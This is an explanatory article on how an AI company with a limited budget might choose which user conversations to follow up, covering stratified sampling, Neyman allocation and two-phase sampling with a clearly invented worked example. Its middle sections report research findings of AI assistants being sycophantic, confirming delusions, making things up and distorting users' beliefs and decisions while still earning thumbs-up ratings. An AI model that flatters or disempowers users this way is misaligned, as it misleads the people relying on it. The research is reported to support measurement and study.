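# Choosing Which AI Interactions to Follow Up When the Budget Is Limited

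## What is a follow-up, and why must someone choose which interactions get one?

A follow-up is a later check on how someone's use of an AI system turned out. It may be an interview, a survey or an expert review, and it takes place days or weeks after the interaction, which is the single conversation or task being checked. A company that runs an AI assistant can learn a good deal from the transcripts of its users' conversations, but it mostly can't see what users then did with the answers or whether it went well. Following up on every interaction would cost too much, so someone has to choose which ones to check. Much of what people know about choosing well comes from older fields with the same problem, such as official surveys and tax audits.

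Suppose a bookkeeper tells an AI assistant that her job is wearing her out and asks whether she should leave it. The assistant answers that leaving sounds reasonable and helps her write her resignation letter. She then presses the thumbs-up button, which is an immediate rating, a judgement that a user gives during the interaction or just after it. The follow-up is a phone call six weeks later, in which an interviewer asks whether she resigned, whether she has found other work, how she is paying the rent, and whether she would still give that answer a thumbs-up.

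Questions like hers are common. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations with its assistant, Claude, and narrowed them to about 639,000 from separate users. Roughly 6% of these sought personal guidance, and 26% of that guidance concerned work and careers. In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) tested AI models on five kinds of high-stakes question: quitting a job, breaking up, having children, moving away and making large investments. But Anthropic's researchers could not tell from transcripts how people had acted on the guidance, or whether they would have decided differently without it, and they suggest interviewing people afterwards. An interview can establish what the bookkeeper did, but it is weaker evidence of what she would have done had she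 never asked.

The *stakes* of an interaction are how much good or harm could come of it, judged before the outcome is known. *Severity* is how bad the outcome was, judged afterwards. The bookkeeper's question has high stakes whatever happens next, but if she resigns and finds a better job, there is no harm and so no severity. A question about a filing deadline, on the other hand, looks routine, but the user may lose a residence permit if the answer gives the wrong date.

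Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, make nearly the same distinction. They had a language model grade 1.5 million Claude conversations for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and separately counted the cases where the distortion had visibly happened. They identified those cases from signs within the same conversation, such as a user who came back and wrote "I should have listened to my own intuition". Because people who regret taking advice often never return to say so, the researchers treat their count of actual distortion as a lower bound.

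Stakes are easier to measure, because a language model can score them from the transcript alone. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which 2,302 participants talked with the model GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about health, careers or relationships. Automated graders rated the main piece of advice in each conversation on how consequential it was, how hard it was to reverse and how long it would take to carry out, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score. Their rubric lists career moves as highly consequential and job changes as something a person can undo with some effort. (They use "severity" to mean how serious the user's problem was at the outset, not how badly things turned out.) A stakes classifier is a trained model that gives every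 interaction such a score. High scores do go with real decisions, since more than 60% of the people who received high-stakes advice later said they had followed it.

### What a follow-up costs

Immediate ratings are nearly free, but they are a limited substitute for follow-ups because few users give them. *UXBench* (2026) counts 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sampled sessions with AI assistants (0.16%), and suggests this is probably because users get almost nothing from pressing the button. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports thumbs ratings in about 120 of some 6,300 conversations with a coding assistant (2%). Users also do not always stand by their rating once they have acted on the answer.

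Follow-ups cost far more, starting with payment for people's time. Luettgau and colleagues paid participants at least £12 an hour for the first session and, to keep them in the study, £18 an hour for a second session two to three weeks later. About 95% came back. These were volunteers from a paid research panel, though, and users who never signed up for a study will presumably be harder to bring back. If an assistant had a million conversations a month, following up each one with a half-hour interview at £18 an hour would cost £9 million a month in payments to users alone. The interviews would take 500,000 hours a month, which is full-time work for about 3,000 interviewers.

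A smaller study gives a similar feel for the price. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE, which asks the user to rate a conversation soon after it and asks again when an incoming email suggests that the user has acted on the advice. Eight people used it for two weeks and received between $40 and $100 each. The study ended with 71 conversations that had both an early and a late rating, so each pair cost somewhere between $4.50 and $11 in payments, before anyone had paid the researchers. (The money also covered a daily diary.)

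Follow-ups also require waiting. In the BITE study, the second rating came an average of 44 hours after the first, which may be long enough to judge a recipe or a homework answer. It takes longer to learn whether a resignation turned out well or badly, and more money can't shorten the wait. By the time the bookkeeper can say how it went, the company may have replaced the model that advised her, and she may have partly forgotten what it told her. To help with the forgetting, BITE shows users the original question and answer again.

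Users also have limited patience. Gebreegziabher and colleagues worried that constant surveys would disrupt people's work, so BITE asks only about conversations on nine topics where some later action is likely, and users can dismiss the request. National statistics offices have the same worry about people who answer repeated surveys. Statistics Canada advises survey designers in its guidelines, *Sampling*, to replace part of the sample each round where the burden on respondents is a concern.

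The loss of privacy may be the hardest drawback of a follow-up to measure. Sharma and colleagues used a tool that summarized groups of conversations, so nobody had to read an individual's chat. But before an interviewer can ring the bookkeeper, someone must connect a transcript about her exhaustion with her name and telephone number. BITE keeps the user's browsing history on the user's own computer and asks permission each time before sharing the part from between a conversation and its follow-up. Most participants had few concerns about this, but one still called the research "a bit personal". People probably least want a stranger to bring up the conversations with the highest stakes.

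### Three uses for one budget

A company that can afford some follow-ups may want to estimate how often things go wrong across all its interactions. It may also want to find serious individual cases, so that it can help the user or repair the fault, or to collect training data, which here means examples of answers and how they turned out, from which a model can learn. A single follow-up can serve all three purposes, but each purpose requires a different list of people to call.

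Calling a user who asked for a packing list and had a pleasant holiday doesn't help a company find disasters, but it does help the company estimate how common they are. Without such users in the sample, nobody can tell whether disasters happen to one user in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Training also requires both good and bad outcomes on comparable questions, because a model can hardly learn what separates good career advice from bad if every example ended badly. It also matters how often a kind of question comes up. When Anthropic's researchers set out to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, their automated grader had found it in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. They chose relationships for the new training data because that topic had more sycophantic conversations in total. They were working from transcripts,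 but a team with follow-up results would face the same choice.

Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012) state the conflict mathematically in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*. They consider a large set of items, some of which are targets (frauds, say), and a limited number of chances to check whether an item is a target. In active search, the score is the number of targets found. In active surveying, the score rises as the remaining variance, or uncertainty, about the total number of targets falls. They contrast both with the usual aim in machine learning, an accurate model.

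Searching for harm, training a classifier and surveying the whole set can call for different choices even when only one check is left. Suppose there are three conversations, and a model puts the chance that each ended in harm at 95%, 50% and 10%, but the third closely resembles thousands of others. A search would check the first, because it is the most likely to be harmful. A common rule for training a classifier would select the second, where the model is least sure. A survey may well use the third, because the result would also be informative about the thousands of conversations like it. Garnett and colleagues remark that checks that serve search or surveying very well can leave a model that is wrong about large parts of the set. Their surveying method relies on a model of which items resemble each other, so the estimate suffers if that model is wrong. A random sample needs no such model,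 which is a large part of its appeal to statistics offices.

Tax authorities have faced this conflict for decades. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of audit that the United States Internal Revenue Service runs side by side. Research audits cover about 15,000 returns a year, drawn at random within groups called strata. The agency uses them to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, which one recent estimate put at $441 billion. Operational audits target returns with high risk scores in order to collect money. The agency uses only the research audits to train the risk score and estimate the tax gap.

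The random audits serve two purposes, yet they are the ones critics attack for burdening people who paid what they owed. The number of random audits had been falling when Henderson and colleagues wrote. An AI company should expect the same objection when it calls satisfied users.

A similar division already exists for AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studies an AI tool that clinicians used at Penda Health, a primary-care provider. Eight days after a visit, Penda phones all eligible patients who consent, and the researchers used those calls to compare patients seen with and without the tool. Penda also lists patients who arrived in a more serious condition, and clinicians in its call centres decide which of them to phone after one day to ask whether they have got worse. Penda can afford to try everyone eligible for the eight-day call, but a company with a million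 conversations a month has to cover every purpose from one small budget. Statistics Canada's advice to survey designers applies to such a company. They should first settle which quantities matter most, because a sample that is ideal for one may serve others badly.

### An invented example

In this invented example, an assistant has 1,000,000 conversations in a month, each counted as one interaction, and the company has money for 2,000 follow-ups. A stakes classifier flags 20,000 of the conversations as high-stakes. Serious harm follows 5% of the flagged conversations and 0.1% of the others.

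| | Conversations | Followed by serious harm | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high-stakes | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Not flagged | 980,000 | 980 | 0.1% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,980 | 0.198% |

The classifier is useful here, since harm is fifty times as common after the conversations it flags as after the ones it doesn't. But almost half of all the harm follows unflagged conversations, because there are so many of them. The flagged conversations also outnumber the follow-ups ten to one, so the company would have to choose among them even if it ignored the rest.

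Real traffic is lopsided in a similar way. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use. These figures measure only the potential for distortion, and nobody has comparable figures for what happened to the users afterwards. Similarly, the company in the example can see how many conversations the classifier flagged, but it needs follow-ups to learn the harm and the rates in the table.

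The *population* is everything the company wants to draw conclusions about, here the month's 1,000,000 conversations. The *sample* is the 2,000 it picks. An *inclusion probability* is the chance that the company picks a particular conversation. A plain lottery gives every conversation the same chance. The company can instead give flagged conversations a higher chance and still call the result a probability sample, if it meets Statistics Canada's condition that all units have "known and positive inclusion probabilities". This means the company must know every conversation's chance, and none can be zero.

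*Bias* is the gap between the true value and the average estimate a method would give over all the samples it could have drawn. An estimate without this gap is unbiased. If the company followed up only flagged conversations and applied the result to the whole month, it would estimate a rate of around 5%, about 25 times the true rate. Calling more users from flagged conversations would not bring the estimate any closer.

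Even an unbiased method will be slightly off in any one month, because another draw would have picked other users. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and its average across all possible draws. According to a rule of thumb in the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Language!* (2008), an estimate has about a two in three chance of being within one standard error of the true value. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, usually uses a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Neither figure accounts for users who can't be reached, refuse to talk or misremember, and the ONS notes that such errors would remain even in a survey of the entire population. According to Statistics Canada, precision usually depends more on the size of the sample than on the fraction of the population it covers, so it matters less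 than one might expect that 2,000 is a tiny share of a million.

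## What do follow-ups reveal that immediate ratings miss?

A follow-up is worth paying for only if the user's judgement may have changed or she can report something she couldn't have known at the time. Six weeks after giving the advice a thumbs-up, for example, the bookkeeper may think differently of it, or she may know whether she found another job. Very few researchers have gone back to users, but their results suggest that people often think less of an answer once they have used it. A second rating can miss harm too, because some people stay pleased with an answer that misled them.

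### When the same person rates an answer twice

The closest comparison of early and late judgements comes from the trial of BITE, the browser extension that asks for a second rating when a related email arrives. One of the eight participants, an estate agent, relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and passed it on to her colleagues with complete confidence. A colleague then told her that the policy was no longer in force. She confirmed this from another source and revised her rating. When she gave her first rating, she had no reason to doubt the answer.

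BITE captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on scales from 1 to 5. The second rating often differed from the first.

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
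| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

All five averages became less favourable, but only the change in trust had a p-value below the conventional threshold of .05. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if people's judgements had not really changed.

The p-values look high given the counts. If each of the 29 falls in clarity had counted as separate evidence, the p-value would be far below .001. Gebreegziabher and colleagues reported .068, which is what the usual approximation of their Wilcoxon test gives when four people's ratings all change in the same direction. So they probably compared people, not conversations. That method is sounder, since one harsh rater can account for many conversations, but it means that the evidence comes from eight people at most. They also ran five tests. If the tests were independent and nothing had changed,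 at least one would still give a p-value of .045 or lower about one time in five.

Even if the fall in trust is real, bad outcomes may not explain all of it. A rating that starts near the top of a five-point scale has more room to fall than to rise, and a harmfulness rating that starts at the bottom can only go up. Repeated surveys can also change the participants. One said the surveys had made her notice how readily the model agreed with her, and she became warier of its praise. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that rated answers twice without using them in between.

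In interviews, participants mostly said they changed their minds because they had tried an answer or checked it elsewhere. This sometimes raised their ratings. One teaching assistant discussed a school project with a model, then read several papers and raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy. Follow-ups can also identify answers that were better than they first seemed, which a company would want to know before changing them.

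### Which conversations could get a second rating

BITE does not draw conversations at random. It chooses them by a fixed rule:

1. When someone uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in the Chrome browser, a language model assigns the conversation to one of nine topics or to "other". The topics are shopping, jobs and careers, travel, homework, email drafting, relationships, restaurants, fitness and productivity.
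2. If the conversation belongs to one of the nine topics, a pop-up asks for the first rating. Conversations classed as "other" drop out here.
3. When the user later opens an email in Gmail, the same model assigns the email to a topic.
4. BITE compares the email with earlier conversations on the same topic. It counts the different words that the two texts share and divides by the number of different words that appear in either. If the result is above 0.5, it asks for the second rating.

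On the second form, users also report whether the conversation influenced their decision. At this point, BITE requests their browsing record, which covers the sites visited, the times and the page titles. Three of the eight participants wanted even finer control, such as choosing which web addresses to share. The record also helped participants remember what they had looked up before deciding.

The word-overlap rule is stricter than it sounds. Suppose a conversation about a trip contains 400 different words, and the airline's email contains 100, all of which also appear in the conversation. The score would be 100 divided by 400, or 0.25, and BITE would ask nothing. Even two texts with the same number of different words must share more than two-thirds of them to pass. The rule therefore favours emails that repeat much of the conversation over a short notice of a cancelled flight or a two-line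 rejection from an employer. Bad news may well be shorter than good news, so the rule would then tend to skip the conversations that went wrong.

Topic labels introduce further errors. When Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested the labelling model on 200 conversations from a public dataset, it chose the right topic for 77% of them. BITE also can't capture conversations on a phone, and some participants said they had used their phones.

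Homework made up 69% of the events that BITE captured, as might be expected when five of the eight participants were students. Shopping made up 9.6%, productivity 7% and travel 5.8%, and careers and relationships were rarer still. The fall in trust therefore mostly concerns help with assignments, judged about two days later, and is weak evidence about advice to resign.

The results do not extend to AI use as a whole, because conversations classed as "other", including coding, creative writing and general knowledge, had no chance of a second rating. In the Claude traffic that Sharma and colleagues studied, software development alone made up about 40% of use. The question about a filing deadline, where a wrong date means someone loses a residence permit, would probably be classed as "other" too. Neither a longer trial with more people nor a later correction would solve this, because the sample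 contains no data from which to estimate results for the excluded conversations.

Even within the nine topics, nobody knows the inclusion probabilities, because they depend on whether somebody emails the user, how soon, and in what words. If the bookkeeper resigned in person and then heard nothing from employers, no email would trigger the second rating. The trial therefore fails both parts of Statistics Canada's condition that inclusion probabilities be known and positive. This matters little for a trial meant to show that the tool works. A company that wanted to estimate how often answers go wrong would have to add a random draw from all its conversations, including those that no email follows.

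### What people did with the advice

An email only suggests that someone has acted. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice from GPT-4o, Luettgau and colleagues asked people directly. They randomly assigned the 2,302 participants to nine groups. In eight of these, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the researchers varied how cautious and how specific the model's advice was meant to be, and whether the model could see personal details about the participant. The ninth, a comparison group, talked to the model about hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, 2,190 people answered again.

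Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The difference of 16 percentage points is still large, but a company that phoned only users with personal problems would have no comparison for the 75.6% and could overestimate the advice's influence. Among people with personal problems, those who discussed careers were less likely to follow the advice than those who discussed health (65% against 73%). Giving the model access to personal details raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The other changes to the model's instructions made no reliable difference.

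The trial provides little evidence that people were more careful when more was at stake. They followed high-stakes advice slightly less often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People who described their problems as the most serious followed the advice least often, but 62% of them still followed it.

However, most participants raised fairly low-stakes issues, so the trial provides little evidence about high-stakes ones. The researchers also didn't assign the stakes at random, and someone who brings a grave problem to a chatbot may differ in other ways from someone who asks about a sleep routine.

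### How they felt later

The trial also shows how an immediate measurement can mislead. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem had lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies, but two to three weeks later the difference was gone. Luettgau and colleagues think talking about hobbies had briefly cheered people up. Without the follow-up, the study would have suggested that personal advice makes people feel worse.

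The advice also didn't make people feel better in the long run than chatting about hobbies did. People who followed the advice reported better well-being at the second session than people who didn't, but the same was true of suggestions about hobbies. Perhaps acting on any suggestion does people good, or perhaps people who are ready to make changes are also the ones whose mood is about to improve. A company that interviewed only people who had asked for personal advice could easily credit the advice with the whole improvement.

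It could also count harm that would have happened anyway as caused by the advice. In every group, about 6–8% of participants got markedly worse on short questionnaires about depression or anxiety, and the hobby group did no better than the others. If the invented assistant's users were similar, 2,000 follow-ups would find between 120 and 160 people who had got markedly worse, even if the assistant had harmed none of them. The invented company's table has the same limitation because it counts serious harm that *followed* a conversation, and some of those 1,980 users would have come to harm without any advice. To learn how much harm the assistant causes, the company needs a comparison group. It could, for example, randomly assign users to different versions of the assistant and follow up both groups.

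Some immediate questions do predict what people will do. Participants who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to report later that they had. Once the researchers accounted for intention, ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was added almost nothing to the prediction. So a company that can ask only one question at the end of a conversation may learn more from "Do you plan to do this?" than from a thumbs-up, although the answer won't show whether the plan worked.

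These results rely on participants' own reports of what they did. Some may have said yes to please the researchers, and the high figure for the hobby group suggests that it didn't take much to count as following advice. The trial also provides little evidence about bad advice, because a filter checked the model's replies and replaced any it judged harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. A single 20-minute conversation also differs a good deal from months of confiding in a chatbot.

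### High ratings for risky conversations

Both trials are too small to provide much evidence about rare harms. Sharma and colleagues had a large enough sample, 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, but they used language models to analyse the transcripts and did not contact any users. They call the distortion of a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions *disempowerment*, and they graded each conversation's potential for it from none to severe. A conversation had severe potential to distort beliefs if, for instance, the assistant confirmed a delusion or made something up.

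Severe cases were rare. In its summary of the study, Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. At those rates, the invented assistant's million conversations would include about 770, 480 and 170 such cases. A random sample of 2,000 conversations would contain, on average, fewer than three of them in total.

Signs that the distortion had happened were similarly rare, appearing in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs (about 1 in 2,100) and 0.018% for actions (about 1 in 5,600). Among conversations with at least moderate potential, these signs were more common when the user treated the assistant as an authority or was attached to it. A company could use these features to decide whom to call, but the users who show them may also find a call most intrusive.

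The researchers examined a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-up. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgements or actions. A company that followed up only on conversations with a thumbs-down would therefore tend to miss these.

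Stanford (2026) reports a similar pattern in a *Science* study by its computer scientists. Users preferred an AI that agreed with them about their personal conflicts, even though it left them less empathetic and more convinced that they were right.

When a conversation contained signs that a user had acted against their own values, or had adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average. This doesn't show that people turn against bad advice once they have lived with it, because the researchers compared different conversations and never asked the same user twice. They also often identified actions against a user's values from the user's own expressions of regret. People who write "you made me do stupid things" will naturally give fewer thumbs-up, so their low ratings only confirm the unhappiness already clear from what they wrote.

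The evidence that users rate risky conversations higher also has weaknesses. Users choose whether to rate, and they may do so mainly when an answer is very good or very bad. Timing may also explain part of the difference, because the share of thumbs-up and the share of risky conversations both rose over the period. Risky conversations were therefore more common in months when users gave higher ratings overall. The same pattern did appear across different subjects of conversation, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that people rate more generously when they talk about relationships than about code.

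Users whose beliefs seemed to have become distorted are the hardest case for follow-ups. They had adopted false ideas with the assistant's encouragement, and some had ended relationships or lost money over them, yet they gave more thumbs-up than average and most showed no regret. If an interviewer asked them for a second rating, they would probably give another thumbs-up. A follow-up can only catch this kind of harm if it asks what happened, including practical questions such as how the user is paying the rent, or if an expert checks the original answer.

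Immediate approval matters beyond the choice of follow-ups because developers train models partly on what people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model, which is trained to score answers roughly as people would, favors disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and let the preference model choose among them. Its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. So it didn't favor these answers as strongly as the thumbs-up figures might suggest, but it did little to discourage them. This result doesn't show whether ratings given in hindsight would train a better model.

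### Do AI companies follow up with their users?

No AI developer appears to have published a programme that samples conversations and later asks those users how things turned out, though one might do this privately. Penda's calls to patients come close, but Penda is a healthcare provider that only has to check visits to a few clinics, and its patients expect to hear from it.

Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask about 81,000 people what they want from AI and what they fear. The interviewer asked a fixed list of questions, then adapted its later questions to the replies. These interviews covered people's general hopes and experiences, not the outcome of a particular AI answer. According to an Anthropic help page, the company was still using the interviewer on its consumer plans after March 2026, and it collects account data along with the responses.

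In another pilot, Anthropic analysed about 250,000 conversations for each of three outside research groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR. Like the disempowerment study, this pilot used stored conversations.

An AI interviewer would replace the 3,000 full-time interviewers needed to call every user, but each user would still have to give up half an hour. People might be more candid with an AI than with a stranger on the phone, or they might be less willing to answer at all.

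The company would still have to match each interview to the right conversation, and that conversation would have to still exist. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so to study changes over a year, Sharma and colleagues had to use rated conversations, which it keeps longer. A company that plans to ask the bookkeeper about her resignation after six weeks or six months has to choose her conversation early and get her permission to keep it.

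## How should the budget be divided between high-stakes and ordinary interactions?

The company in the invented example has money for 2,000 follow-ups, to divide between 20,000 flagged conversations and 980,000 ordinary ones (those the classifier didn't flag). The best split depends on what the company wants to estimate. To estimate the number of serious harms as precisely as possible, it should use about 250 follow-ups on flagged conversations. If it wants to estimate the total severity of the harm instead, and harms after flagged conversations are ten times as severe as the others, it should use about 1,170. Both figures come from a formula that is about a century old.

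### Drawing at random, or taking only the top

The simplest rule is to choose conversations at random, giving each a 1 in 500 chance of a follow-up. The company would find about four serious harms a month on average, and none in roughly one month out of fifty. Each harm found stands for 500, so a month with three gives an estimate of 1,500 and a month with six gives 3,000. The standard error is about 990 harms, half the true total of 1,980. With an error that large, the company could hardly tell whether a new version of the assistant had halved the harm or doubled it.

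More follow-ups would reduce the standard error slowly, because halving it takes four times as many. To bring it down to 10% of the true total, the company would need about 50,400 follow-ups, or 25 times its budget.

The opposite rule is to follow up only flagged conversations. Following up 2,000 of them would find about 100 serious harms, so a company that only wants to find and help harmed users should probably do this. But even if the company checked every flagged conversation, it would miss all 980 harms after ordinary ones. If a faulty update doubled those harms, the company's figures would not change.

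The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman (1934) also considered leaving out the less promising groups when he worked on a survey of the Polish working class. He thought it was not always wise to omit districts where only 5% of people were workers, because they might contain as many workers in total as districts where 60% were, and those workers' families might live quite differently. Harm after ordinary conversations may also differ in kind from harm after high-stakes ones. If a user loses a residence permit because the assistant gave the wrong filing date, the assistant needs a different fix than if a user resigns on its bad advice.

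A company might also pick 2,000 conversations by hand, rather than at random, so that they match the month's traffic in topic, length and language. *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling* (Fienberg and Tanur, 1995) describes how this approach failed in Italy, where the statisticians Gini and Galvani had to discard most records of the 1921 census and kept those of 29 large districts out of 214. They chose the 29 so that their averages on seven characteristics matched the whole country's, but the sample differed widely from the country on other characteristics. Gini and Galvani took this as a reason to doubt sampling in general, but Neyman showed that the problem was how they had chosen the districts. The characteristic that matters to the company is harm, which it can't see when it picks the conversations and so can't match.

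### Sorting first, then drawing at random

Stratified sampling uses the classifier without relying on it completely. The company sorts all conversations into groups, or strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. It then multiplies the rate of harm in each sample by the size of the stratum and adds up the results.

Suppose the company follows up 247 flagged conversations and finds 12 harms, and follows up 1,753 ordinary ones and finds 2. It would estimate 12/247 × 20,000 = 972 harms in the flagged stratum and 2/1,753 × 980,000 = 1,118 in the ordinary one, or 2,090 in total. Each flagged follow-up represents 81 conversations and each ordinary one represents 559, which is a simple case of inverse-probability weighting. The estimate is unbiased however the company splits its budget, as long as both strata get some of it. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't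 bias it.

The split does affect the standard error. Let *N* be the number of conversations in a stratum, *n* the number of follow-ups there, and *S* the standard deviation, which measures how much outcomes differ from one conversation to the next. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate *p*, *S* is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*). That makes it 0.218 for flagged conversations and 0.032 for ordinary ones. The variance of the estimated total, which is the square of its standard error, is then

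N₁²S₁²/n₁ + N₂²S₂²/n₂

(This leaves out a small correction that matters only when the sample is a large part of the stratum.)

One more follow-up in a stratum lowers the variance by about N²S²/n². Suppose the company starts by dividing follow-ups in proportion to traffic, with 40 flagged conversations and 1,960 ordinary ones. One more flagged follow-up would then lower the variance by about 11,900, while one fewer ordinary follow-up would raise it by only about 250. The company should therefore keep moving follow-ups to the flagged stratum until the gain equals the loss. At this best split, NS/n is the same in both strata, so each stratum's sample is proportional to its size times its standard deviation.

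Statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation, because Neyman derived it in his 1934 paper. Fienberg and Tanur point out that the Russian statistician Tchouproff had published it about a decade earlier. They attribute Neyman's failure to cite him to an oversight.

In the example, *N* times *S* is about 4,360 for the flagged stratum and 30,970 for the ordinary one, so the flagged stratum gets 12% of the 2,000 follow-ups, or 247. This split cuts the variance by about 37% compared with the lottery, as much as increasing the number of random follow-ups to 3,165 would. The standard error falls from about 990 harms to 790.

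The standard error is still 40% of the true total. Nearly nine-tenths of the remaining variance comes from the ordinary stratum, where 1,753 follow-ups find fewer than two harms on average. In about one month out of six, they would find none. The company would then estimate a total of about 1,000 harms, with a standard error of only about 280 because it would have seen no variation in the ordinary stratum. Its 95% confidence interval would miss the true total. One month's follow-ups are too few to estimate harm this rare precisely. If the rates stayed the same all year, pooling twelve months would reduce the standard error to about 12% of the true total.

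### When some follow-ups cost more

A follow-up on the bookkeeper's resignation may take an hour on the phone, while a short survey may be enough for a question about a recipe. When costs differ, the company should seek the largest reduction in variance per pound spent. The best sample size in a stratum is then proportional to NS/√c, where *N* is the number of interactions in the stratum, *S* is the standard deviation of their outcomes, and *c* is the cost of one follow-up. If a flagged follow-up costs four times as much as an ordinary one, the company should halve the ratio of flagged to ordinary follow-ups it would use if costs were equal. With money for 2,000 ordinary follow-ups, it would do about 110 flagged ones and 1,560 ordinary ones.

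The company may not know in advance how many follow-ups it can afford, because some users talk for ten minutes and others for an hour. Kadane, in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata*, faced this problem in an audit of a government database, where the relative costs of the strata were fairly easy to guess but the absolute costs were not. He shows how to order the checks so that the variance is as low as possible for the money spent, wherever the auditor has to stop. If a company called all its ordinary users first and then ran out of money, it would have no follow-up data on the flagged ones.

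### When some harms count for more

The highest-stakes conversations get 247 follow-ups, fewer than many people would expect, because the company has asked only how many serious harms there were. A lost home therefore counts the same as a lost week's wages.

Suppose the company instead scores each harm by severity, with 10 for harms after flagged conversations and 1 for the others. The true total severity is then 10,000 + 980 = 10,980. The standard deviation in the flagged stratum rises tenfold, so the formula now allocates about 1,169 follow-ups to that stratum and 831 to the ordinary one. Compared with the lottery, the variance falls about 18-fold, and the standard error drops from 65% of the true total to 15%.

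| Follow-ups (flagged / ordinary) | Serious harms found, on average | Standard error of the number of harms | Standard error of total severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 4 | 50% | 65% |
| 40 / 1,960 | 4 | 50% | 63% |
| 247 / 1,753 | 14 | 40% | 26% |
| 600 / 1,400 | 31 | 43% | 18% |
| 1,169 / 831 | 59 | 55% | 15% |
| 2,000 / 0 | 100 | no valid estimate | no valid estimate |

The split that is best for measuring severity gives a worse count of harms than the lottery does. If managers call more users from flagged conversations because those conversations seem to matter more, but still report the number of harms, the extra calls can make their main figure less reliable. They first have to decide how much more one harm counts than another, and then estimate a weighted total.

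The weights can't be determined statistically, so someone has to decide whether losing a home is three times as bad as losing a week's wages, or a hundred times. The flagged stratum would get about 590 follow-ups at a ratio of three and about 1,870 at a ratio of a hundred. A company that can't agree on a ratio, or wants to estimate both totals, can compromise on 600 flagged follow-ups, which keeps both standard errors within about three percentage points of the best possible.

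The calculation also assumes that every harm after an ordinary conversation is mild. If ten of those 980 harms were as severe as the lost residence permit and scored 100 instead of 1, the standard deviation in the ordinary stratum would rise about tenfold, and the best number of flagged follow-ups would drop from 1,169 to about 240. The company would be unlikely to discover this from its own sample, because 831 ordinary follow-ups have less than a 1% chance of including any of the ten. Before it moves most of its budget to flagged conversations, it needs other evidence that the classifier rarely misses a severe harm, such as a review of complaints.

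### When sorting the conversations also costs money

So far we have assumed that the classifier is free. A small model may cost almost nothing to run, but careful grading by a large one might cost 5p per conversation. Grading the whole month's conversations would then cost £50,000, while 2,000 half-hour interviews at £9 each would cost £18,000.

The company can grade a large random sample of conversations instead of all of them, sort the graded conversations into strata, and follow up a smaller sample from each stratum. This is two-phase sampling, which Neyman called double sampling. The first phase shows how common each kind of conversation is, and the second shows how each kind turns out. *Lectures and Conferences on Mathematical Statistics and Probability* (Neyman, 1952) reprints Neyman's 1938 article on how to divide the money between the two phases.

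In his solution, the variance has two main parts. One is a²/m, where *m* is the number of costly measurements and *a* is the average standard deviation within the strata. The other is b²/M, where *M* is the number of cheap measurements and *b* measures how far apart the strata's averages are. If a costly measurement costs *A* and a cheap one costs *B*, the best plan makes *m* proportional to a/√A and *M* proportional to b/√B. Cheap measurements are therefore worth buying when *B* is low and the strata's averages are far apart.

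Neyman's three worked examples show that two-phase sampling isn't always more precise than spending the whole budget on costly measurements of a plain random sample. In the first, the costly measurement costs four times as much as the cheap one and the three strata overlap heavily. Two-phase sampling then has a variance about 6% higher than the plain sample's. In the second, the costly measurement costs 40 times as much, and the plain sample's variance is 46% higher than the two-phase one. In the third, the cost ratio is four again but the strata are further apart, and the plain sample's variance is about 15% higher.

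For the invented company, an interview costs 180 times as much as a grading, so the second example is the closest match. The company could grade about 12,000 random conversations for £600 and flag about 240 of them. It could then interview all of those users and about 1,690 of the others, and stay within £18,000. The variance would be about 34% lower than with 2,000 random interviews. Grading all million conversations for free would lower it by only slightly more, 37%, because 12,000 gradings are enough to estimate the high-stakes share of traffic (2%) accurately.

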